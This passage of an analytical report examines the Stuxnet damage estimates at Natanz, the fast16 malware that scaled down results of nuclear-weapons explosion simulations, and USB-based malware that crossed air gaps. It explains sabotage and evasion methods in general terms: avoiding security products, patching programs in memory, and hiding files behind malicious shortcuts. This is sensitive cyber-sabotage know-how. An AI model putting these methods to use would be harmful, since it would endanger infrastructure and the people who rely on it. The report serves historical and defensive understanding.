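Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, which implies that they had broken. That is a little over 11 percent of the 8,692 that inspectors counted at the peak in November 2009. TechRadar's *How the mighty have fallen* (2026) repeats a popular claim that Stuxnet took out a fifth of Iran's centrifuges. The 11 disconnected cascades contained 1,804 centrifuges, about a fifth of the total, but a cascade can be disconnected without every centrifuge in it being broken.

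IR-1s also failed without sabotage. Officials close to the IAEA put the normal failure rate at up to 10 percent a year, or roughly 200 centrifuges in three months at a plant of this size. If 1,000 failed in about that time, the normal failure rate would not explain some 800 of them.

The centrifuges in module A26 may have failed because Iran used poor components or assembled them carelessly. But many of them had been running for months, and Albright and colleagues argue that a manufacturing fault doesn't explain why they took so long to fail.

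Stuxnet fits the timing better, though not perfectly. The speed version began to spread among Iranian companies in late June 2009 and could easily have taken several months to reach the plant. It could therefore have caused the large losses in the winter, but it probably arrived too late to cause the decline that had begun by August. The older pressure attack or ordinary technical trouble could have caused that first decline.

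The first module, A24, shows no comparable damage. Iran may have quickly replaced the broken centrifuges there, or Stuxnet may have stayed inactive. The code started the speed attack only if it found enough motor power supplies of two particular makes, one Iranian and one Finnish, and Iran had also bought others from German and Turkish companies. The IAEA did not know which ones Natanz used, so if the plant was the target, the attackers knew more about its equipment than the inspectors did.

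Iranian officials contradicted each other. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of the country's atomic energy organisation, said in November 2010 that Westerners had sent a virus to Iran's nuclear sites more than a year earlier, but that his staff had caught it before it did any harm. Six days later, news agencies reported that President Ahmadinejad had admitted that enemies had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". His admission is some evidence of damage, since governments seldom invent successes for their enemies. But he said the software was installed in electronic parts, which could also mean components that someone had tampered with before delivery.

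Stuxnet is the best available explanation for most of the excess failures, though Albright and colleagues called it only a reasonable one.

### More uranium from fewer centrifuges

While Iran was losing these centrifuges, the plant's output of low-enriched uranium, the kind that power stations use, rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010. It stayed at the higher level for many months.

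The cascade counts suggest how this was possible. Module A26 had six cascades enriching in both November and February. Unless Iran moved machines around in between, the 11 disconnected cascades were among the 12 that held no gas and produced nothing. The speed attack could also strain empty rotors, though differently from full ones. Albright and colleagues add that the operators probably repaired the productive cascades first.

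The plant also had problems that are not visible in its total output. Between February and August 2010 it used more uranium gas than before to make the same amount of product, which may mean the centrifuges were working less efficiently. Six cascades in A26 were still out of use in August. In mid-November Iran briefly halted all enrichment after widespread fluctuations in the centrifuges, and gave no reason. Iran may have been repairing damage or clearing Stuxnet from its computers.

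Stuxnet had little effect on the long-term growth of Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium. According to the Cato Institute, an American think tank, the stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. A report quoted in 2011 by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn found that Stuxnet had slowed the expansion of the plant but had not delayed the growth of the stockpile.

### Several years, three months or nothing

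Estimates of the delay vary widely. Gupta's *How Stuxnet changed cyber warfare* (July 2026) still says Stuxnet reportedly set enrichment back by several years. Langner estimates two years. Slayton's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) puts the setback at less than three months. Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) finds the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and suggests Iran may even have benefited.

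The inspectors' figures allow a rough check. If six cascades were out of use for six to nine months in a plant with about 4,000 working centrifuges, the plant lost between six and ten weeks of production, which is close to Slayton's figure. The loss would be smaller if those cascades would have stood idle anyway.

Stuxnet could have delayed Iran by two years only if it caused much more loss than the machines it broke. More than half of the centrifuges installed at Natanz were not enriching in 2010, and if sabotage was the reason, the loss was several times larger than the broken machines alone. The counts do not show why the others were idle. Langner himself says that Iran seemed in no hurry to build up its stockpile, which could explain the idle centrifuges without sabotage and weakens his two-year estimate. He also accepts that Stuxnet didn't significantly reduce output, so his estimate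 can only refer to growth that didn't happen.

The output data show that Stuxnet neither stopped Iranian enrichment nor made it shrink. It may still have slowed the growth, but the data are not enough to tell, because nobody knows how fast Iran would have expanded without it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* quotes Barzashka as saying that growth might have been faster without Stuxnet, but that there was evidently no setback.

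She argues that Iran benefited because it protected its nuclear sites more carefully after the discovery, which made further cyberattacks harder. Other countries also paid less attention to the programme because they believed it had suffered a major setback. She also thinks the attack was badly timed. According to Firstpost's summary of her argument, a delay would have been valuable if Iran had already begun to produce material for weapons, but in 2009 and 2010 it was not close to doing so.

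The point about timing is persuasive in hindsight, but the attackers may not have been able to wait, because they could not know how long their access would last or when Iran would change its equipment. The point about foreign beliefs can also support the opposite conclusion, since governments that thought Iran had been set back had less reason to bomb it and more time to negotiate. *The troubling Stuxnet effect*, an opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, argues that the delay helped diplomats reach the nuclear agreement of 2015. A real delay of two or three months could hardly have mattered to an agreement five years later, but the belief that Iran had lost several years might have.

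### Loss of trust in the equipment

The calculation above leaves out the time engineers spent looking for faults that did not exist. Langner thinks the attackers wanted to make it seem that the people who ran Iran's control systems could not understand them. He writes that few things frustrate engineers as much as failures without a cause. Iran's control system gave its engineers false information during one attack and stale information during the other.

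There is little evidence of how large this effect was. Langner compares Iran with Pakistan, which went from nothing to enriched uranium in two years, while Iran took more than ten despite having more money and better electronics. But most of those ten years came before Stuxnet, and Iran's trouble with its rotors may go back as far as 1987. The comparison shows that the engineers were already struggling, which made them good targets for this kind of attack, but not how much worse Stuxnet made things.

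Before the worm became public, the engineers would naturally have blamed failures on the rotors, the assembly or their own mistakes. Afterwards, they also had to suspect every laptop and imported part. Iran already had some experience of compromised imports, because a foreign intelligence service had reportedly sabotaged Turkish power supplies for the motors at a smaller pilot plant in Natanz. Checking everything takes time, so the discovery of an operation can add to the delay it causes. But the checks also make the next operation harder, which is Barzashka's point about Iran's new caution.

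### Who can afford such an attack

Many politicians and analysts believe that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, and that weak states or small groups can therefore do serious harm to strong ones. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that scholars also lean towards thinking attackers have the advantage, but have not reached a consensus. It leaves open whether advances in AI will eventually favour attackers or defenders. Slayton and Lindsay both use Stuxnet to argue that physical sabotage, at least, favours rich and well-informed states.

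Slayton, who compares an operation's value to each side with its cost, thinks Stuxnet probably cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran, and that most of the money went on intelligence. Engineers pass on much of what they know about running a plant without writing it down or storing it on a computer, so the attackers needed human spies to learn how Iran regulated the pressure in its cascades. Spies are expensive and may get caught.

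Lindsay cites a report that the Bush administration authorised $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That figure covers more than Stuxnet but excludes the staff, equipment and experience that the intelligence agencies already had. Iran seems to have spent very little on defence. It used default passwords and left known software flaws unpatched. After Stuxnet was discovered, security companies around the world analysed it at no charge to Iran.

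These figures support the claim that the attack was expensive, but they are weaker evidence about the cost of defence. Iran spent little and failed to notice the sabotage for years. A defence good enough to stop Stuxnet would have cost more, though the measures Lindsay lists were cheap and would have helped. Slayton also warns that the expense will not deter a determined state, because both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme far more than anything they spent on Stuxnet.

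A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that such attacks also suit strong states because cyberattacks work best for attackers who can deter retaliation. In the few known cases, capable states attacked much weaker ones. The ability to deter retaliation matters for covert sabotage only after discovery, but Stuxnet's makers had to reckon with being discovered.

Langner agrees that Stuxnet required a state, mainly for the intelligence, infiltration and testing, but he denies that imitators would need one. Few countries have a plant like Natanz, but power stations and chemical plants everywhere use standard control systems from a handful of vendors, often set up in almost the same way. Someone who has worked in one plant knows a good deal about the others, and control engineers are often badly paid and so easy to recruit. Attackers could use the same code against many sites at once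 and accept that it would fail at some.

They could also do without concealment, which Langner estimates took well over half of Stuxnet's development cost. Langner attributes most of that share to the pressure attack, in a passage that appears in Schneier (2013), *More on Stuxnet*. This is consistent with the difference between the two versions, since the speed attack was far simpler and far less well hidden.

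In September 2026 a pseudonymous developer published a supposed reconstruction of Stuxnet's source code. According to TechRadar, the reconstruction remained unverified and untested, some developers called it a fake, and the original source has never leaked. Imitators would have more use for the general method than for code written for one Iranian plant. WTOP News' *America 250* (2026) calls Stuxnet a blueprint that others could still follow. In Langner's account, the method starts with the physical weakness of a process and works backwards to the controls that could exploit it. He adds that Stuxnet mostly misused normal functions of the controllers, which vendors change more slowly than they fix programming errors.

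Slayton and Lindsay disagree with Langner less than it seems, because they are mainly concerned with precise, hidden damage to a unique plant, while he is concerned with open damage to ordinary ones. Unwritten knowledge is a serious obstacle if only the staff of one secret site have it, but a much smaller one if the attackers can hire a former employee of a nearly identical plant.

The record up to 2014 favoured the sceptics. Stuxnet was the only cyberattack Lindsay knew of that had damaged physical infrastructure, and Langner admitted that he could not explain why America's adversaries had not tried something similar. The lack of attacks counts against the idea that imitation was both easy and attractive, but it doesn't prove that such attacks are difficult, because capable groups may have had no reason to carry one out.

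An attacker who wants to remain unnoticed also can't make most of the savings that Langner describes, because making damage look like bad luck still requires studying and imitating the ordinary failures of a particular site. Attackers who give up secrecy can act faster and do more damage, though usually with less control over the result. Even if Langner is right about open attacks, covert sabotage like Stuxnet remains expensive, and a standard control system would reduce only part of the cost.

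## fast16: malware that falsified nuclear weapons simulations

The fast16 malware did its damage by falsifying calculations. It altered the results of one kind of explosion simulation, which matters for designing nuclear weapons, and left everything else on the engineers' computers working normally. Stuxnet also gave its victims false readings, but only to hide the physical damage it did to centrifuges. The makers of fast16 had a working version by 2005. Security researchers explained its purpose in the spring of 2026, and it is still unclear whether any victim ever noticed it.

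### From a leaked name to an explanation

*fast16* (2026), by the American security company SentinelOne, is the first public analysis of the malware. It examines the only version anyone has recovered. According to dates in the code, the makers built the part that alters results on 19 July 2005 and the part that spreads it on 30 August. Developers can falsify such dates, and the installed malware did copy the dates of genuine Windows files to blend in. The year is still credible because the part that alters results can't run on Windows 7 or later, and the spreading method suits the loosely protected networks of the early 2000s.

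The name fast16 became public in April 2017, when an anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. One tool helped NSA operators avoid clashes with other intruders. It searched each hacked computer for known malware and displayed advice, such as an instruction to pull back. The advice for fast16 was unlike the rest: "Nothing to see here – carry on". The leak did not include fast16's code.

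The code turned up on VirusTotal, a public service that checks suspicious files. *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the upload to 2016. *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, from Kim Zetter's newsletter Zetter Zero Day, dates it to October 2017 and suggests that one of the Shadow Brokers may have uploaded it. The file drew little notice, and when SentinelOne published its analysis, only one of the antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged it, with limited confidence.

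Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at SentinelOne, found the file in 2019 while searching old malware for traces of Lua, a small scripting language embedded in several advanced spying tools. The file looked like an ordinary Windows service, but it contained a file path left over from a developer's computer, which included the name fast16. He then tried for years to work out what the code did, without success.

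Accounts differ on how much artificial intelligence helped. According to Zetter Zero Day, Guerrero-Saade and his colleague Vitaly Kamluk decided to use AI to determine the code's purpose. But in NPR's *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?*, a radio programme from June 2026, the two men say that Guerrero-Saade wanted to test AI tools on a puzzle with no published solution. Kamluk, who was to supervise the test, first spent about two weeks solving the puzzle himself so that he could judge the answers. He then had the AI models check his work. If this account is right, AI mainly confirmed a human analysis.

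They presented their findings at Black Hat Asia in Singapore in April 2026. They knew that fast16 corrupted precise calculations but could only guess whose. In May, Symantec's *Fast16* mostly answered that question. Symantec's analysts had also analyzed Stuxnet, and this time they had help from the Institute for Science and International Security, the research group that had assessed the damage at Natanz.

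### How it spread and what it changed

The part of fast16 that SentinelOne calls the carrier installed the malware and copied it to other Windows computers through ordinary file sharing and remote administration. It checked each computer's address and copied itself only to machines on the local network. This restriction, which the later versions of Stuxnet lacked, probably helped fast16 stay hidden for so long.

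It also meant that somebody had to bring the code to the first computer, and no published source explains how. Zetter Zero Day describes the target as air-gapped, which is plausible for a secret weapons programme, but the published analyses of the code don't establish it. Malware that stays on its local network would suit an isolated laboratory, but it would equally suit one whose owners closely watched its outside connections.

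Before installing itself, the carrier looked for 18 security products, mostly firewalls, and normally stopped if it found any. SentinelOne thinks the list reflects the products the attackers expected to find on their targets' networks. The attackers evidently chose to leave a computer uninfected rather than risk an alarm.

The other main part was a driver, which loaded when the computer started and sat between the disk and the programs. Whenever a program loaded from the disk, the driver checked its code against 101 rules, each describing a short, distinctive sequence of instructions. If the code matched, the driver changed the program in memory. Reinstalling the simulation software would not have helped, because the driver would have altered the new copy as soon as somebody ran it.

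Most of the rules dealt with finding the right place in the program and diverting it. The code inserted there scaled numbers. SentinelOne's analysts had expected typical malware behavior, such as stealing data or letting in other intruders.

According to Symantec, even in the right program the routine acted only in full-scale simulations of high explosives compressing a very dense metal, which the company identifies as uranium from the values in the code. The routine waited until the simulation was well advanced and then lowered certain results. Most variants did this gradually, so that a graph of the results would curve downward instead of dropping suddenly. Engineers who used the same software to simulate car crashes got correct results, as did anyone who tested it on a small standard problem, as careful users normally do.

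### Why a second infected machine proves nothing

Suppose an engineering firm uses software to calculate how much a crane can lift before its arm bends, and the correct answer is 100 tonnes. Malware on the firm's network makes the software report 90. An engineer who doubts the figure repeats the calculation on a colleague's computer, but that computer has the same malware and also reports 90, so the engineer trusts the wrong figure more. On a clean computer outside the firm, the same software with the same input reports 100.

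Each computer outputs the true value plus its own error. When the engineer subtracts one result from the other, the true value cancels out, leaving only the difference between the errors. Both infected machines have an error of minus 10, so the difference is zero, as it would be if both errors were minus 50. A clean machine has no error, so comparing it with an infected one shows the full effect of the malware.

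Comparing results from two computers is a good way to catch accidental errors. If each machine independently gives a wrong answer once in a thousand runs, both will be wrong in the same run about once in a million, and they will hardly ever be wrong by the same amount. Malware that copies itself from one machine to the other makes both give the same wrong answer. SentinelOne points out that a calculation on a separate system would have foiled the operation, and that the malware's ability to spread made such a calculation less likely.

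If an infected machine and a clean one give different results, the engineer knows only that one of them is wrong. To find out which, the engineer needs a check that is independent of both, such as a third computer from another network or a physical experiment. Engineers traditionally use a simplified problem that can be solved by hand, but this would probably have misled the users of fast16, because the malware did not alter simpler simulations.

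The attackers' caution made the sabotage easier to detect. A computer with one of the 18 security products normally stayed clean, even on an infected network, so a simulation run there would have given the true result. Whoever ran it could have noticed that the result differed from those of infected computers, though they might well have blamed the clean one. The attackers presumably judged that antivirus alarms were a greater danger, or knew that the computers that mattered had none of these products.

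Switching to different software might not have helped either, because fast16 attacked at least two competing programs. A physical test would have been a better check, but David Albright, the physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, believes that Iran, the suspected target, was relying on simulations alone at the time. A secret programme also can't ask a university to check its calculations. Guerrero-Saade says the Institute had reported that Iranian scientists were using software they should not have had, so they could hardly ask the maker for technical support.

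The same weakness affects any long computation that nobody repeats on independent equipment, including the training of an AI model.

### Ten versions of the software

Each new version, or build, of a simulation program has a slightly different sequence of instructions, so a rule written for one build may not match the next. Symantec found that the 101 rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build. To write these rules, the attackers must have had a copy of each build, or at least detailed knowledge of its code.

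At one point in the order of the groups, support for an older build comes after support for a newer one. Symantec suggests that, if the makers added the groups in that order, the victims may have noticed something odd, blamed the new version and gone back to the old one, and the makers then added support for that too. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told Zetter that the makers seemed to be following what the engineers were using. The makers may therefore have had a continuing source of intelligence, such as a spy, a supplier or access to the network.

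This reading is plausible but not certain. The makers could have added builds in whatever order they obtained copies, or learned late that a second team was still using old software. They could also have covered every build they could get without knowing which ones the victims had, since an attacker who couldn't correct the code after release would have good reason to be thorough. The evidence does make it unlikely that the makers wrote the rules all at once from a list of official releases, because such a list would have given them the builds in order.

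All the rule groups are in a driver built in July 2005. If the makers added them one by one as the users changed software, the operation had already been running for some time by then, perhaps years, and earlier versions of fast16 must have existed. The Institute's report, whose opening appears in Homeland Security Newswire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, calls it a "multi-year sustained operation". That conclusion depends on the same assumption about how the makers added the rules.

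### Which programs it attacked

SentinelOne turned the rules into search patterns and ran them against a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns. SentinelOne offered the three best matches as candidates: LS-DYNA, an American program for simulating crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese program for designing buildings; and MOHID, a Portuguese model of water flow.

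Symantec confirmed that LS-DYNA was a target and identified a second, a similar program called AUTODYN. Its analysts found that the code inserted after a match checked for settings and a piece of text specific to these two programs. This is stronger evidence than a match alone, because programs built with the same tools can share sequences of instructions by coincidence. Symantec accepts that some rules may be for other simulation software, and its researchers told Zetter that there may be one more target they could not identify.

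The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026) treats the question as settled in Symantec's favour, which seems right. In their own report, as updated on 7 May, Guerrero-Saade and Kamluk still said they had not been able to identify all the targeted programs, although NPR's programme implies that they worked out the target themselves from an old copy of LS-DYNA.

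The difference matters because the candidates suggested different crimes. Kamluk told NPR that he was terrified when he first saw the matches, because he thought somebody wanted to corrupt the work of civil engineers and put lives at risk. In April, Antiy treated the three candidates as established targets. It concluded that the attackers wanted to weaken a country's construction and water management as well as its nuclear work, and warned of collapsing bridges and dams. Symantec's findings remove most of the support for this. Designing a bridge does not involve compressing metal with explosives, so the known routines would not have altered the calculations.

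### False failure or plain nonsense

Researchers agree that fast16 made the results wrong, but they disagree about what the engineers were supposed to believe. According to Zetter Zero Day, which draws on interviews with Symantec's researchers and Albright, the altered results made successful designs look like failures. The engineers would then have changed their calculations or design and tried again without ever getting the result they wanted. Albright thinks small reductions would not have seemed odd to them.

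Symantec's written report is more cautious than its researchers' remarks to Zetter. It leaves open whether users saw a false failure, a false success or merely an anomaly. The malware changed only single values, while a simulation calculates many related ones, so an expert might have noticed that they were inconsistent. Each step of a simulation also builds on the last, so a false value in one step can distort the next in unexpected ways. In one of Symantec's tests, the altered simulation showed the metal more strongly compressed than it should have been, so by that measure the design would have looked better than it was.

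Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent researcher's analysis from April, also suggested that the malware produced false successes, so engineers would think a material stronger than it was and then see it fail early. The researcher said this was a guess and that he had no solid evidence of the target. Antiy also expected hidden defects, and described the changes as tiny, often beyond the fifth significant digit, and harmful only as they added up. Symantec's analysis contradicts that description because it found far larger reductions.

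Albright doubts that false results would ever have reached real equipment. He expects the engineers would have noticed a problem, failed to find its cause and begun to quarrel. The return to an older build fits this account better than one in which the victims fully believed the results, since satisfied users have no reason to go back. But that return is inferred from the same ambiguous ordering of rules, so it is weak evidence.

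The malware's makers may not have needed the engineers to believe anything in particular about the design. Zetter's sources think the makers wanted to delay a bomb, not to spoil a finished one. A false failure would have delayed the work by sending the engineers after a problem that did not exist. A false success would have caused a later, more damaging delay, because more work would have rested on it by the time the design fell short in a physical test. Results that made no sense would also have caused delay, but they would have given the engineers the best reason to suspect the computer.

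Thakur points out that people still mostly trusted computers in 2005, and Guerrero-Saade thinks managers would have doubted their scientists long before their machines. Sabotage that falsifies calculations is therefore harder to recognize than sabotage that breaks centrifuges. It leaves no debris to examine, and the obvious explanation for a wrong result is that somebody made a mistake.

Falsifying simulations does less lasting damage than breaking centrifuges, because the victims can correct a false result by running the simulation again on a clean machine. Much of the delay therefore depends on the sabotage staying secret. Even after discovering it, however, the victims would not recover the time already lost, and they would have to work out when the infection began and repeat every important calculation since then.

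### Five years before Stuxnet?

The title of SentinelOne's report places fast16 five years before Stuxnet, measured from when fast16 was built to when Stuxnet was discovered. Within days, Antiy objected that Stuxnet was exposed in 2010 but first attacked earlier, so the real gap was much shorter. Zetter Zero Day goes further and calls the two operations contemporaneous. Each claim is defensible because each dates Stuxnet from a different event.

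| Event in Stuxnet's history | Date | Time after fast16's carrier was built |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of command-server addresses | November 2005 | 2 months |
| Reported sabotage test in the United States | early 2006 | about half a year |
| Upload of the oldest known version | November 2007 | 2 years and 2 months |
| Public discovery | June 2010 | almost 5 years |

A fair comparison would use the same milestone for both operations, such as the first working version, but those dates are unknown. The recovered fast16 may not be the first version, and most dates inside the early Stuxnet are unreliable. Of the four comparisons, the one with the 2007 upload is the most useful because it compares the oldest known code from each operation. The Hacker News and Symantec both put that gap at about two years. It does not show when either first ran on a victim's computer.

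SentinelOne also calls fast16 the first operation of its kind, though it is only the earliest known. The file sat in a public collection for most of a decade before anyone could explain it, so others may be there too.

Zetter uses her timeline to argue that the two operations belonged to one campaign by the United States and its allies against Iran's nuclear programme. The dates are consistent with this, but they don't show that the same governments were behind both operations or that both had the same target.

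### Was Iran the target?

The code shows which programs its makers targeted and what kind of simulation they wanted to falsify, but it contains no country's name. Symantec says the attackers were almost certainly after nuclear weapons research. The code strongly supports that inference, since few people outside that field need to simulate explosives compressing uranium.

The evidence that Iran was the target is weaker. Zetter Zero Day reports that nuclear experts are "certain" of it. Albright, the expert it quotes, says the timing, the necessary access and the focus on uranium point to Iran, but he can't exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. The title of his institute's report calls Iran only a "credible target".

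The case that Iran was the target rests largely on the software. Albright says academic publications show that people in Iran were using both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN in those years, and SentinelOne cites reporting that links LS-DYNA to Iran's research on explosives for a weapon. But both programs were also common in ordinary industry, so their use in Iran is weak evidence. Guerrero-Saade also argued to NPR that nobody has ever heard of cyber sabotage of this kind in that era against anything but the Iranian nuclear programme. That is thin support, because so few cases are known and nobody had heard of fast16 itself until 2026.

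The dates also pose a difficulty. A 2007 American intelligence assessment found that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003. Israeli and German services agreed about the halt but held that the work resumed in 2005, while Albright believes that it continued on a much smaller scale, mostly on computers. If the American assessment was right, it is unclear whose software changes the attackers could have been following up to 2005. Either some simulation work continued, or the target was elsewhere, or the groups of rules do not reflect what real users did. The attackers may also have acted on the belief, common among intelligence services at the time, that Iran's programme was still active.

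### Who made it, and did they use it?

The best evidence of authorship is the line in the leaked NSA tool. The tool's list was meant to help operators tell friendly malware from hostile malware, and an instruction to carry on suggests that fast16 was friendly. That would point to the NSA itself, another American agency or an ally. It could also mean that the NSA knew of the malware and considered it no threat to its own work. The odd wording leaves both explanations possible, but the first fits the list's purpose better.

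SentinelOne also reports that the code contains version marks in a style from the Unix computers of the 1970s and 1980s, which is rare in Windows software of 2005. It infers that the developers were experienced engineers from a government or military environment. Engineers at universities and older companies have the same habits, so the marks are weak evidence of nationality. The developers also had to understand both the software and the physics of the simulation, which is better evidence that a state was involved.

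Antiy states as fact that fast16 is American, but SentinelOne does not. Zetter Zero Day writes that the United States, Israel or another ally was likely responsible. When NPR asked, the NSA and the CIA said they had nothing to offer, and the Israeli military did not reply. American or allied authorship is the most probable explanation, but the attribution depends heavily on a single line in a stolen file.

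That line is also the best evidence that somebody used fast16. The NSA would have had little reason to warn its operators about a driver they could never encounter on a real computer. Guerrero-Saade argues that the malware must have been in use because otherwise he could not have found it. His argument is less convincing, because a thief could have uploaded the file from the makers' collection, as Zetter suspects.

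There is no evidence of fast16's effect. No victim has come forward, and there are no inspectors' figures from which to estimate a delay, as there were for the centrifuges at Natanz. Albright says the malware could have been "very disruptive". Antiy writes that Iran's investigators failed to find fast16 after Stuxnet was exposed in 2010, which assumes that it was on Iranian computers and that Iran would have announced finding it.

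### The charge of psychological warfare

Antiy published its reply on 25 April, two days after SentinelOne's report. Antiy praises the technical work and accepts most of it, but criticises the motive. The report appeared when negotiations with Iran were close to collapse and a new war was possible, and Antiy thinks the purpose was to frighten America's adversaries with a capability older and better hidden than Stuxnet. Antiy cites the researchers' dramatic language, such as Kamluk's description of the malware as a nightmare, and their reference to Iran's suspected breaches of the 2015 nuclear agreement. It also objects that SentinelOne does not judge whether the operation was legal.

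In support, Antiy describes SentinelOne's ties to the American government, including orders from US authorities, which Antiy says rose from 12 percent of the company's total in 2021 to 37 percent in 2025. If these figures are correct, SentinelOne has a reason to please Washington, but they don't show that Washington had any part in this publication. Antiy has its own interests too. It lists the Chinese military and ministries among its customers, and a chapter of its reply covers an older quarrel with SentinelOne over how to classify American hackers.

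The timing has an innocent explanation. Black Hat Asia takes place every year, and the researchers say they solved the puzzle earlier in 2026 while testing AI tools, though outsiders have only their word for this. Guerrero-Saade confirmed to NPR that he had been in touch with American and Israeli intelligence before publishing. He declined to give details but said he met no objections. The services may have welcomed the publicity, or they may equally have had no reason to protect code that was two decades old and could not run on modern versions of Windows.

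The publication could unsettle Iranian engineers, intentionally or not. Zetter Zero Day calls the revelations a reminder to Iran that nothing in its nuclear programme is safe from digital sabotage, and compares their possible effect to the mistrust that followed Stuxnet's exposure. But the published analyses also showed the engineers how such falsification works, and that running an important simulation on a computer from outside the network can expose it.

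## Malware carried on USB drives, and a failed attempt on North Korea

Most known malware for isolated networks steals information without causing damage. Spies and saboteurs both have to get code across the air gap, so espionage cases are the best available evidence of how well air gaps work. In nearly every documented case, the code crossed on a USB drive. There is also one report of a failed sabotage attempt, in which the United States prepared a relative of Stuxnet for North Korea but could not get it to the right computers.

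### Seventeen families of malware

ESET (2021), a Slovak antivirus company, compared the 17 then-known malware families built to work across an air gap. Four of them had become public in the first half of 2020. All 17 used USB drives to cross the gap, attacked Windows computers and were designed to spy. At least one, presumably Stuxnet, could also carry out sabotage.

Most of these families worked through a computer with an internet connection, which the attackers infected by ordinary means, such as an email attachment. When someone plugged a USB drive into that computer, the malware placed malicious code on the drive, and the user carried it to an isolated computer. Stolen files came back on the drive, and the connected computer sent them to the attackers. A few families involved no connected computer, and ESET concludes that somebody near the target must have prepared the drive and later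 collected the data from it.

About half of the malware families could only carry data out. The rest could also carry commands in on the drive, though usually just a few simple ones, such as copying certain files.

More than three quarters of them relied on malicious shortcut files or on the Windows feature that starts programs automatically from a drive. Microsoft had fixed more than ten serious flaws in how Windows handles shortcuts over the previous decade, but those fixes help an isolated computer only if someone carries them in and installs them.

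ESET found that every family was used for spying partly because it counted only malware with a hidden channel that carries data out of the isolated system, whether or not the channel also carries commands in. A program that crosses the gap, damages the system and sends nothing back would not qualify. The published analyses of fast16 describe no such channel, so ESET might have left it out even if it had known what the code did. The study is good evidence that spies rely on USB drives, but it provides little evidence of how often anyone has tried to damage an isolated network.

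The evidence for three of the 17 families is also weaker, because ESET had no samples of their code and knew of them only from Vault 7, a leak of CIA documents.

### The infection of US military networks

In 2008 a worm called Agent.btz infected classified and unclassified US military computers. The Pentagon kept this secret until August 2010, when Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn described it in a magazine article (Associated Press, 2010).

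ITPro's *Infected USB caused biggest US military breach ever* quotes Lynn's account that someone plugged an infected flash drive into a laptop at a base in the Middle East, and the worm copied itself onto a network of Central Command, which directs US forces in the region. In a talk in New York summarised by CHDS, an American centre for homeland security studies, Lynn said the worm reached the classified network when somebody used a thumb drive to move data there from the unclassified one. Until then, he said, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated".

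It is unclear whether any secrets got out. Lynn wrote that the worm had created a foothold from which data "could be transferred" to servers under foreign control. The security news site Threatpost reports the transfer as fact. If the classified network had no outside connection, another drive would have had to carry the data out, and Lynn did not claim that this had happened.

Lynn also wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive. An article from the American think tank Brookings says insiders doubted this. When its author asked Lynn, he repeated that the worm was tied to a foreign intelligence service but would not discuss the forensic evidence. Threatpost says Agent.btz was reportedly a variant of SillyFDC, an older worm that copied itself through storage devices, which gives the doubters some support. ESET says some experts attribute Agent.btz to Turla, a hacking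 group linked to Russian intelligence, while others are unconvinced.

If the doubters are right, the case is stronger evidence against air gaps. A fairly ordinary worm may have reached a classified network, which a spy agency can spend years trying to do, because somebody needed to move files.

The Pentagon spent nearly 14 months removing the worm. It banned removable storage devices at first but later lifted the ban. The infection hastened the creation of US Cyber Command, though Brookings says military leaders were already considering a similar reorganisation.

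### GoldenJackal

The best-documented recent intrusions were carried out by GoldenJackal, a group that spies on governments and diplomats. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes attacks on a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024. ESET also identified an earlier attack on a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus. Help Net Security's *GoldenJackal APT group breaches air-gapped systems in Europe* dates that attack to 2019.

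At the embassy, GoldenJackal used a USB drive to carry programs from a connected computer to isolated ones. A tool that ESET named GoldenDealer was already running on the isolated computer and ran the programs as soon as someone plugged in the drive, so the user did not have to open anything. When the drive was plugged back into the connected computer, another tool there took the stolen files from it and sent them to the attackers.

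ESET did not find every part of this chain. According to SecurityWeek, it believes that another component copied the files from the isolated computer to the drive. This inference is safe because the files did reach the drive.

For the later attack, the group built new tools and gave the infected computers different jobs. Some collected and sorted files, some passed commands to other computers, and some sent the files out. This arrangement suits a partly isolated network, where few computers have contact with the outside.

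CPO Magazine reports that some researchers link GoldenJackal to North Korea, while others see similarities to a Russian intelligence group. The embassy attack had begun by August 2019, but ESET did not describe it publicly until October 2024.

### Cases since late 2024

Most of the newer reports describe tools that could cross an air gap, without confirming that they did.

*APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and attributes to North Korea. One tool hides the files on a USB drive and replaces them with malicious shortcuts of the same names. When a user tries to open one on another computer, the shortcut infects that computer. A second tool uses the drive to deliver commands and bring back data. Park does not name any isolated network that the attackers reached. The attackers' bait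 was an Arabic translation of an article from a North Korean newspaper, and Park suggests the target may have been someone interested in North Korean media.

The evidence is weaker for SnakeDisk, a USB worm that IBM discovered in August 2025 and attributes to a group aligned with China. The worm is designed to run only on computers in Thailand. In *Hive0154, aka Mustang Panda, drops updated Toneshell backdoor*, Mühr and Chung suggest that the group may want to reach isolated government systems there. SnakeDisk checks the country by querying a website, which an isolated computer can't reach, but it carries on if the request fails. This fits their suggestion, although it could also be careless programming. The program that SnakeDisk installs receives commands over a network connection, so on an isolated computer it could run but would receive none.

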